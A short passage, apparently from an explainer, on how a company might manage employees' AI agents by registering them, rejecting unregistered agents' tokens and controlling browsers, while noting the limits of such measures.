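The company can also give registered agents a ready-made connection to its mail and documents, and have those systems reject tokens from unregistered agents. That gives Amara a reason to register hers. Rejecting tokens won't stop an agent that works through her logged-in browser, so the company may also have to control which browsers and add-ons run on its computers. Even then, she could photograph an invoice with her phone and give it to a chatbot at home.
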